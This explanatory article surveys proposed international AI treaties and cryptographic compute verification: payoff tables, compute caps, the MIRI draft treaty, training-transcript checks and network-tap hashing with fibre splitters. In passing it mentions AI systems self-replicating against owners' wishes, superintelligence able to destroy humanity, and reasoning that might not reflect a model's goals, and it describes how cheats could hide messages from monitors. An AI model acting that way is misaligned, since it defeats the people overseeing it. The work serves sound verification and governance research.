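# International agreements to restrict dangerous AI capabilities, verified by cryptographic monitoring

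## What is being proposed, and what does a reader need to know first?

An international agreement to restrict dangerous AI capabilities would commit states not to build AI systems with certain abilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons, or not to build them until agreed safety conditions hold. Cryptographic monitoring is one way for each party to check that the others comply. Equipment in and around data centres would produce mathematical evidence about the calculations that ran there, while revealing as little else as possible. No such agreement is in force. Proposals range from mutual warning of AI emergencies to a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines mutual warning among other arrangements, and the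 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to ban superintelligence.

Most of the proposals begin with hardware. A developer creates an AI model by *training*, in which a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce answers, code or images. Both happen on *AI chips*, processors built for large parallel calculations, such as data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Calculation is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A treaty might cap the FLOP used to train any one model. Training also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy those and send them across a border unnoticed. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. As Harack and colleagues note, a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the lithography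 machines for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture.

### Why a promise may fail

A government or company might accept slower AI development if monitoring showed that its rivals had accepted it too. Fear of slowing down alone already affects domestic politics. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lobbyists appear to have turned back a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and the Chinese government has retreated from stricter proposals of its own. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing frontier AI, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds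 such tools, so it has an interest in the request.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem with a numerical example in which two states each choose whether to pause or to advance in secret. Each outcome has a number for each state, and a higher number is better for that state.

| | State B pauses | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | A: 2.5, B: 2.5 | A: 0.6, B: 3.2 |
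| **State A advances** | A: 3.2, B: 0.6 | A: 1.0, B: 1.0 |

The table's numbers come from a short formula. Each state values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two states share control equally unless one advances while the other pauses, in which case the advancing state gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4, so the table illustrates how the incentives work but does not measure anything about real governments.

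A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). B faces the same comparison, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A signed promise does not change any of the payoffs in the table.

Monitoring can lower the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose that B discovers A's breakout in time with probability *p* and then resumes its own programme, which brings both states back to 1.0. Cheating is then worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) to A, which falls to 2.5, the payoff from the pause, when *p* is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of discovery would therefore be enough to make cheating unprofitable, provided that B responds. If B discovered the breakout and went on waiting, A would still collect 3.2. In Gan's numbers B does respond, because resuming gives it 1.0 and waiting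 gives it 0.6. Even at the threshold, a state that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time, and a government that regards the forbidden capability as a threat to its survival would probably want much better odds. Monitoring also does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome of the game, and neither state will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

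Monitoring may also reduce the incentive to break an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes up the objection that such agreements are unstable because parties gain by breaking them. It compares agreements by how much the first party to defect improves its chance of winning the AI race. If hardware controls make it hard to build a large lead, that party has less to gain.

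Some authors reject the premise that breaking out of the agreement (3.2) is worth more than a mutual pause (2.5). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which a state would break the agreement only if it believed the other side was breaking it, so verification need not be perfect. Under Gan's formula, breaking out would be worth less than the mutual pause if one state's breakout carried a risk of catastrophe above 34%, instead of 20%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for both views. In its model, a mutual pause can be stable when governments give enough weight to the danger of losing control of AI, but racing is the only stable outcome when they give it little weight, above all when the rivals are nearly level. The paper argues that perceptions of the danger are rising, but concedes that the scope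 for a moratorium currently looks limited. The prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for designing a monitoring system, since a system that can deter a state tempted to break out should also reassure one that fears the other side will.

### Rule, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate three things that can fail separately. The *rule* is what the parties promise, for example not to train a model with more than a certain number of FLOP. *Verification* is how they find out whether everyone keeps the promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Enforcement* is what the parties do about a violation; in Gan's game, it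 is the other state's decision to restart.

A rule has to concern something that leaves evidence. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference among the properties that can be verified today or in the near future. But Baker and colleagues stress that even flawless proof that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a risk test, does not show that those limits keep anyone safe.

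Arms control agreements differ in how much they need verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. Harack and colleagues draw this comparison and expect AI to resemble the chemical case, because an undetected violation could matter a great deal. They add that escaping the prisoner's dilemma takes enforcement as well as verification.

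Some designs deliberately combine verification and enforcement. For example, a chip that refused to run an unlicensed job would do both. Baker and colleagues urge caution because verification without restraint can concentrate power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Why inspectors cannot simply look

Some earlier agreements worked because the weapons were large. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, since governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up, and until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 states checked nuclear limits without the other side's cooperation. A satellite can show the size of a data centre but not which calculations run inside it. The same hardware can serve a chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report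 notes that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a state's claim to be doing "only inference" needs a separate check.

A human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools, according to a report by Harack and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. Inspectors can count chips and trace cables, but to establish that none of those chips did anything forbidden last month, they would have to account for all the work the chips did that month.

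States and companies have good reasons to refuse inspectors full access to their code, training data, weights and activity logs, even though such access would be the obvious way to check compliance. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. The logs contain customers' data, and armies and intelligence agencies will use AI on state secrets. The openness that proves compliance may therefore also make a state less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. Inspections can also threaten commercial secrets, and the risk to the biotechnology industry's secrets is another reason why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol.

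The tradeoff gets worse as a check exposes more irrelevant information. A method that proved compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the tradeoff entirely. This is why the proposal uses cryptography, which has tools for proving things about data without handing the data over.

### Fingerprints, proofs and signed statements

The *prover* operates the monitored hardware and must show that it complied. The *verifier* checks whether it did. Under a mutual agreement, each state would be both.

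The basic tool is the *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard algorithm computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a well-designed algorithm, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. The prover can therefore give the verifier a hash in advance as a *commitment*, which ties the prover to data the verifier has not seen. The prover can also add a *digital signature*, computed with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the prover, so the prover cannot later deny making the commitment.

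A data centre might run 1,000 jobs in a month. After each job, the prover writes a record of the program, the data and the result, and sends the verifier a signed hash of the record. The record itself stays in the building. At the end of the month the verifier picks entries at random, and for each one the prover must produce a record that matches the hash the verifier already holds. If 30 of the records document forbidden training and the verifier picks one of these, the prover can hand over either the true record, which exposes the violation, or an invented one, which does not match the hash. Opening 13 entries gives a 33% chance of hitting at least one of the 30, roughly the threshold in Gan's example. Opening 50 raises the chance to 79% and still leaves 95% of the log unseen.

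A commitment proves only that a record has not changed since the prover committed to it, so a prover who invents a record and then hashes it will still pass the test. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to hash everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The resulting log would still cover only the chips that the verifier knows about.

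The opened records may also contain the secrets that the prover wants to protect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the prover load the selected data into a secure environment inside its own facility, which would send the verifier only a finding in a format agreed beforehand. The same draft warns against reading too much into a failed match, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit and software can misjudge an unusual case. If the verifier treats every such fault as a treaty violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if it excuses them all, a cheat can pass off real violations as faults. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and decide whether it is a violation.

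A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the toy example, the prover might use one to show that the 1,000 committed jobs together used fewer FLOP than the limit, without opening any records. Policy papers sometimes use the term more loosely. Scher and Thiergart, for example, apply "zero-knowledge" to checks that do not leak sensitive information, whether or not they involve such a proof.

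In *attestation*, a chip uses a built-in private key to sign a statement about which software it is running, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. This depends on the key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracted the key could fake a chip's reported location, and that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

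## Which capabilities would be forbidden, and how could the ban be written as rules that can be checked?

States have not agreed on which AI capabilities to forbid, but two narrower commitments exist. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI as unacceptable, and the United States and China have agreed not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. More than 200 prominent politicians and scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates, signed a broader proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, announced at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. They urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to implement them. They left the choice of lines open, but their suggestions included bioweapon design, lethal autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear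 warfare, mass surveillance, social scoring, impersonation of people, and AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously.

Writers on dangerous AI usually name five capabilities: help with biological or chemical weapons, autonomous cyberattack, self-replication, automated AI research and superintelligence. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the US think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) worry about fields where attackers could exploit a new ability before defenders can respond. Biology may be one of them. They cite research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. They see more hope for defence in cybersecurity, because developers can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have access to it.

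Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, in the extreme case with no humans involved. People fear that it would produce the other capabilities on the list faster than anyone could prepare for them. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all cover risks from AI that improves AI. Automated AI research is also the subject of the July 2026 letter on pacing frontier AI. Fist and colleagues report that over 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed the letter.

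Some campaigners would ban superintelligence itself. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft treaty, sets out what such a ban could look like.

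An inspector would need different evidence for social scoring, which people do with AI, than for self-replication, which an AI system does itself, perhaps against its owner's wishes. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they see severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons are therefore poorly suited to the kind of monitoring this treaty would use, although they are on the Red Lines list.

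### Why a treaty cannot simply ban the capability

A treaty could ban any AI system able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, but nobody can reliably tell whether a model will have that ability before it is trained. Developers choose the data, the method and the amount of computation, train the model, and then test it to find out what it can do.

OpenAI grades the dangerous abilities of its models on its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first model at that level. If a treaty had forbidden the Critical level, OpenAI would have broken it before it could be sure it had done so. By then the weights existed, and someone could have stolen them.

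Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can give it better instructions, software tools, more time or more attempts, or train it further on similar tasks. They also need the right version of the model. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the version released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. A tester with access only to that version might record refusals and give a low score to a model that OpenAI itself rates Critical. Although a high score proves that a model has the ability, a low score may only mean that the test was weak. This is a problem for a treaty because the inspected party would usually want a low score.

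Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a trained model can do. They limit training computation instead because, before a run starts, a developer can estimate its FLOP but no one can confidently predict the model's abilities.

### Four kinds of rule

*Caps on training computation* forbid training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. An inspector can apply a cap before the model exists, without having to predict what it will be able to do. Caps cover the large, expensive runs that have produced the most capable general models so far, but not dangerous abilities that take little computation to train. They also have no effect on a model that has already been trained.

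A cap is also harder to apply to a state than to a customer of a cloud company. Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days, so a cloud company might recognise one by its size. Scher and Thiergart think this is unlikely to work between states, because a government that controls all the chips can split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless. Inspectors would have to add up the computation used for each model across all its jobs.

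*Limits on chip holdings* restrict how many AI chips a party may own, or how many it may keep outside monitored sites. Inspectors can count chips without reading any code, and a state with few chips would need longer to build a forbidden model if it left the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states had dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. But these limits do not restrict how the permitted chips are used, and a strict limit would take computing power away from medical research as well as from dangerous projects.

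*Required evaluation results* would let a developer deploy a model, or continue training it, only if it scored below an agreed level on tests of dangerous skills such as designing pathogens. These rules come closest to what the parties care about, and they can catch a small, efficient model that stays under every cap. But they are the most vulnerable to weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and they miss any model that its owner never submits for testing. A model's weights already exist when it fails a test, so the treaty would also need to settle who may keep them.

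*Bans on uses or research topics* restrict what people do. A ban on uses applies to both old and new models, so it is valuable once dangerous models exist. To enforce it, inspectors must understand the content of the work, and even then they may be unable to tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine developer or an attacker. A ban on research topics can forbid people from looking for methods that would defeat the other limits, such as a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. It may miss a small group working on ordinary computers, and inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

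### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The MIRI draft relies mainly on limiting computation, chips and research. It defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would never have to prove what a project was for.

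The limits are set in bands and are stricter for further training of an existing model, including any model that predates the agreement.

| Computation in the training run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
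| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the monitored bands, a developer would report each training run before it began and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

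Many models already in use took more computation to train than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from running many of these models, because developers have published the weights. They think it is feasible to prevent large modifications, so they set a limit ten times lower for further training. States have accepted limits below their existing arsenals before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

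The chip rules support these limits. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each state would register the location, type and number of chips in these clusters, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

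One reason for choosing 16 chips is how long an unmonitored owner would need to break the training limits with them. Scher and colleagues assume a low-precision number format in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for a new model, in two years.

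The same calculation is less reassuring for further training of existing models, because sixteen unmonitored chips would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. The draft's training article also sets its limits per run, so a final text would need to add a rule for counting successive runs on the same model together.

The research limits are there because better algorithms would otherwise erode the caps. They would cover:

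- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways to spread training across scattered chips outside monitored facilities;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

States would forbid some of this research and monitor the rest. They could not get around the ban by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting forbidden work in another country. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. That boundary may be hard to maintain, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a general one.

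Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they point to two precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private company produced it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

The paper says its numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and the paper sets its limits low on the view that setting them too high would do far more harm than setting them too low.

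Their draft concentrates on preventing new models and lets existing ones keep running. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for using them to bring superintelligence much closer. They also wrote that once a trained model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. OpenAI's rating of Astra does not prove that this point has come, but it makes their assumption about existing models much less safe. A treaty that only limited training would leave Astra in operation, so one signed now would probably need rules on use from the start.

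### Two lighter designs

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a monitoring system and illustrates it with rules that the United States, China and others might accept. Cankaya also works at MIRI, but these rules don't cap computation. Four of them would need monitoring, and a fifth provides for regular AI safety summits.

The first of the four concerns readable reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers would have to keep these steps readable, and could not build leading models that reason in internal numbers people cannot follow. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also mentions readable reasoning as a property a developer might one day prove to a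 verifier. Cankaya's definition also requires the text to reflect the model's goals and actions accurately. This is harder to confirm than whether the model writes out its steps, because finding the text does not show that it is accurate.

The reporting rule would require developers to report AI systems during and after training. They would give an independent body cryptographic commitments to each saved version of the model, the training data and the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The commitments would cover the scaffold because the same weights can do more with better tools. Another rule would allow developers to deploy only systems on an approved list (a *whitelist*), even inside their own company. To get on the list, a system might have to pass a standard set of tests. The last rule would ban certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud,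 and helping people without clearance with biological and chemical weapons.

Fist and colleagues propose a more conditional policy for the United States that takes up the demand to "pace" automated AI research. Analysts would first specify which activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into other work, such as wider use of existing AI or research that makes further automation safer.

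Fist, Khan and colleagues do not propose a number for any threshold, and they leave open whether a threshold should concern the speed of the research or the capabilities it aims at. They hope that a concrete threshold would make compromise easier between people with different forecasts, since someone who expects automation to change little loses little by accepting a limit they think nobody will reach. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, they say they are not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

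Setting the threshold would be difficult because the available measurements conflict. OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. But Fist and colleagues note that independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. A threshold based on spending might already have triggered a slowdown, while one based on the speed of progress would not have. Spending is much easier to audit, but Fist and colleagues are worried about faster progress.

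| | Scher and colleagues | Cankaya | Fist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent superintelligence | Make AI development and use more responsible | Reduce severe risks from automated AI research |
| Main restrictions | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, research that advances general AI | Unreadable reasoning, unreported systems, deployment without approval, listed harmful uses | Incentives to move resources away from the riskiest automated research once it crosses a threshold |
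| Numbers | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | None | None yet; analysts would set thresholds later |
| AI progress under the rules | Stops for general AI, possibly for decades | Continues with approved systems | Continues, perhaps much faster than today |
| What inspectors need to know | Where the chips are, how much training they do, what researchers work on | What each individual AI job did | How far companies have automated their research, and with what effect |

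Cankaya's rules would forbid much less than the MIRI draft, but inspectors would need much more detailed evidence. Checking the MIRI caps requires a count of the computation in each training run, whereas inspectors enforcing a ban on uses would need to know something about what millions of separate jobs were for. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for forbidden work the hardest violation to detect, and wants the system to record evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model.

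### Are compute caps too blunt?

Cankaya objects that total training computation is a poor indicator of whether anyone is obeying rules like these. A cap treats two runs of 10²³ FLOP the same, even if one produces a translation system and the other a model that specialises in viruses. A cap can also forbid too much. Fist and colleagues want policies to target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be too broad by that standard, because it would forbid training another DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can already download.

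Scher and colleagues accept that computation is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, but they argue that it is relatively easy to define and measure, and that a numerical limit prevents disputes over what a treaty's words mean. Arms control has used similar proxies. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A test's yield is an imperfect measure of how dangerous the resulting weapon will be, but the two governments could write a yield limit into the treaty and argue about measurements instead of intentions.

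More precise rules would revive the arguments about intentions. Cankaya acknowledges that checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, but that deciding whether it belongs there, or whether an answer is evidence of a forbidden use, takes judgement. *Inspector agents* might make many of these judgements. These are AI programs that would read a sample of the records in a sealed environment and report a verdict. The demonstrations so far are modest. Cankaya cites one agent that used data such as power consumption and temperature, the kinds of quantities a cap already depends on, to distinguish training from inference and classify models by size.

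Anthropic's Clio system analyses what customers use its models for. It catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not connect its findings to automatic enforcement. A cheating state could also use an inspector agent's false alarms as an excuse, as it could use hardware faults.

The objection is strong if the cap is the only test, but weaker if the cap is used to select projects for closer inspection, as the lower threshold in the MIRI draft already is. Above 10²² FLOP, inspectors examine the code, the data and the model's abilities, so they can distinguish the translation system from the virus model. The upper limit still covers harmless and dangerous models alike. Its exemptions only partly solve this problem, because officials would have to decide which large projects are safe before anyone has trained the models.

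## How could a data centre show what it has computed without revealing its secrets?

The main proposal is to record everything a data centre does, give the verifier only hashes of the records, and later repeat a random sample of the recorded calculations on sealed computers that report little more than "pass" or "fail". Researchers first worked out a version of this for training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how governments could check each other's large training runs. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

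### Snapshots of the weights

While a large model trains, each AI chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's *firmware* (its built-in control software) would interrupt training at random moments, copy those weights into the prover's storage and keep a hash of the copy for inspectors. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

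A piece of the weights is a long list of numbers, and an inspector can learn nothing from it alone. The prover would therefore keep a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings of the run, and *checkpoints*, complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier would get only hashes of the transcript. When inspectors found a snapshot on a chip, the prover would have to produce a transcript that led to those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the parties would start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next stretch, and check whether the resulting weights were close to the next checkpoint.

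Inspectors would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Shavit considered a run of 10²⁵ FLOP hidden anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. To catch it within 30 days of its end with 90% probability, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips by the same calculation.

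The scheme requires a lot of trust in hardware. Shavit accepts that a state that owns a chip can defeat its protections by taking it apart, so inspectors would also have to look for physical damage. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The parties would also need a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, where the prover could load the real transcript without showing it to the verifier.

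### Catching a forged transcript

A prover could train a model on forbidden data and then falsely state in a transcript that harmless data produced its weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) called the task of ruling this out *proof of training data* and tested several methods for it.

One method ties a training run to its data. The prover hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to seed a public random number generator, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would change the entire order, so the prover cannot easily invent a dataset that leads to a model it already has.

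Another method uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this with *loss*, which is higher when the model's predictions are worse. Their memorisation score for a text is the model's average loss on texts it never trained on, minus its loss on that text. In a genuine transcript, the score for each batch of data should jump at the checkpoint that follows it. The researchers confirmed this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and on published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion weights. They also used the score to detect transcripts that joined two separate runs together or contained invented checkpoints. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests required only 1.3% as much computation as the training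 run.

The score cannot reveal data that the transcript leaves out. Choi and colleagues added unlisted data to one stretch of a run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memorisation test detected neither, but the weights had moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining the stretch exposed the difference. The researchers concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would still go undetected. That is a serious gap if a small, specialised dataset can give a general model a forbidden skill.

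Their method also does not cover *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. That data does not exist until the run starts, so nobody can hash it in advance to fix the seed. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, which rival states would be unlikely to allow. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

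Cankaya's 2026 design does the recording at the cable instead of on the chip. It needs no new AI chips and no computer that both sides trust, and in principle engineers could add it to existing data centres with parts already on sale. Suppose a law firm asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

The request enters a unit of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, which can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A network tap sits on the cable, behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. It computes one hash for each group of packets, the small parcels in which networks carry data. The tap is deliberately simple and does not identify which packets belong to the contract. If each group holds 150 packets and each packet carries one token, a 120-token summary shares its hash with the first 30 tokens of the next customer's answer.

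The verifier and the prover both store the hash and note when it arrived. The prover also keeps the original traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which job.

The number of packets hashed together affects secrecy. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a language model has a vocabulary of only about 200,000 tokens. If every packet carried one token in a predictable format and had its own hash, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and recover the tokens by looking up each hash in the summary. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this, because there are far too many combinations to try.

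Some time later, the verifier challenges the prover to explain the hash. The prover loads the original packets, the relevant manifest entries and the technical details of the job into an *auditing environment*, an isolated group of computers in its own building. It contains at least three clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters should have different hardware and software so that one flaw does not affect them all.

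Each cluster receives the same data, puts the packets back together and checks them against the hash. It then reruns the model on the contract to see whether the output matches the recorded summary. If it does, the cluster checks that the job follows the treaty's rules, for example that the model is on the approved list. The inspector agents discussed earlier would run at this stage.

Running the model again at a practical speed requires AI chips, which are too complex for any party to trust completely. Cankaya would put a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer would send the contract to the AI chips but withhold the recorded summary, then compare their result with it. A compromised chip couldn't copy the summary, so it could only pass by doing the calculation correctly.

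The clusters compare their verdicts before anything leaves the environment. If every verdict is that the job was legitimate, the verifier may learn only that the challenged hash passed. If the clusters detect a violation, they could release the hashes of the suspicious data. If the packets are missing or do not match the hash, the prover has failed the challenge. If the summary comes out differently from the record, the record might be false or there might be a technical fault, so the parties would have to investigate. If the verdicts differ, the clusters release nothing and the parties investigate.

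The prover has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires, so that the verifier can recheck old records as its software improves. Someone who cheats now would therefore also have to evade tests developed later.

The taps are meant to stop the results of a forbidden calculation from leaving the unit unnoticed, though they cannot stop the calculation itself. The records can also show how much of the chips' time and memory the declared jobs used. If those jobs account for nearly everything the chips could have done, little capacity was left for a secret training run.

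### How glass can replace a trusted processor

The verifier wants to supply the tap to be sure the hashes are correct, but the prover does not want a rival's device reading all its traffic. Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on a processor that both trust, since tampering inside a chip can be almost impossible to find.

The design solves this with a *passive fibre splitter*, in which the glass cores of optical fibres are fused together so that light from one fibre continues into several. It contains no electronics or software, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable lets the prover see exactly the data that the verifier receives. The prover can then compute the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

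A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in slight variations of the light. To prevent this, a relay under the prover's control converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends on at times the tap cannot control. The prover could use the relay to change the hashes, so a second splitter, placed after the relay, gives the verifier's device a copy of the output. The device checks that the hashes match the ones it sent.

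The verifier's challenges enter the auditing environment over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover can also watch the fibre for light travelling the wrong way.

Cankaya and colleagues combine the tap with a filter and call the result a Secure Gateway Device. Packets contain fields that the sender can fill with almost any number, so a cheat could hide a message in them. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate them, each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. It also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.

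The design still depends on physical security. Guards, cameras and sensors have to make sure that nobody adds a cable and that the servers do not communicate by radio or through the power lines.

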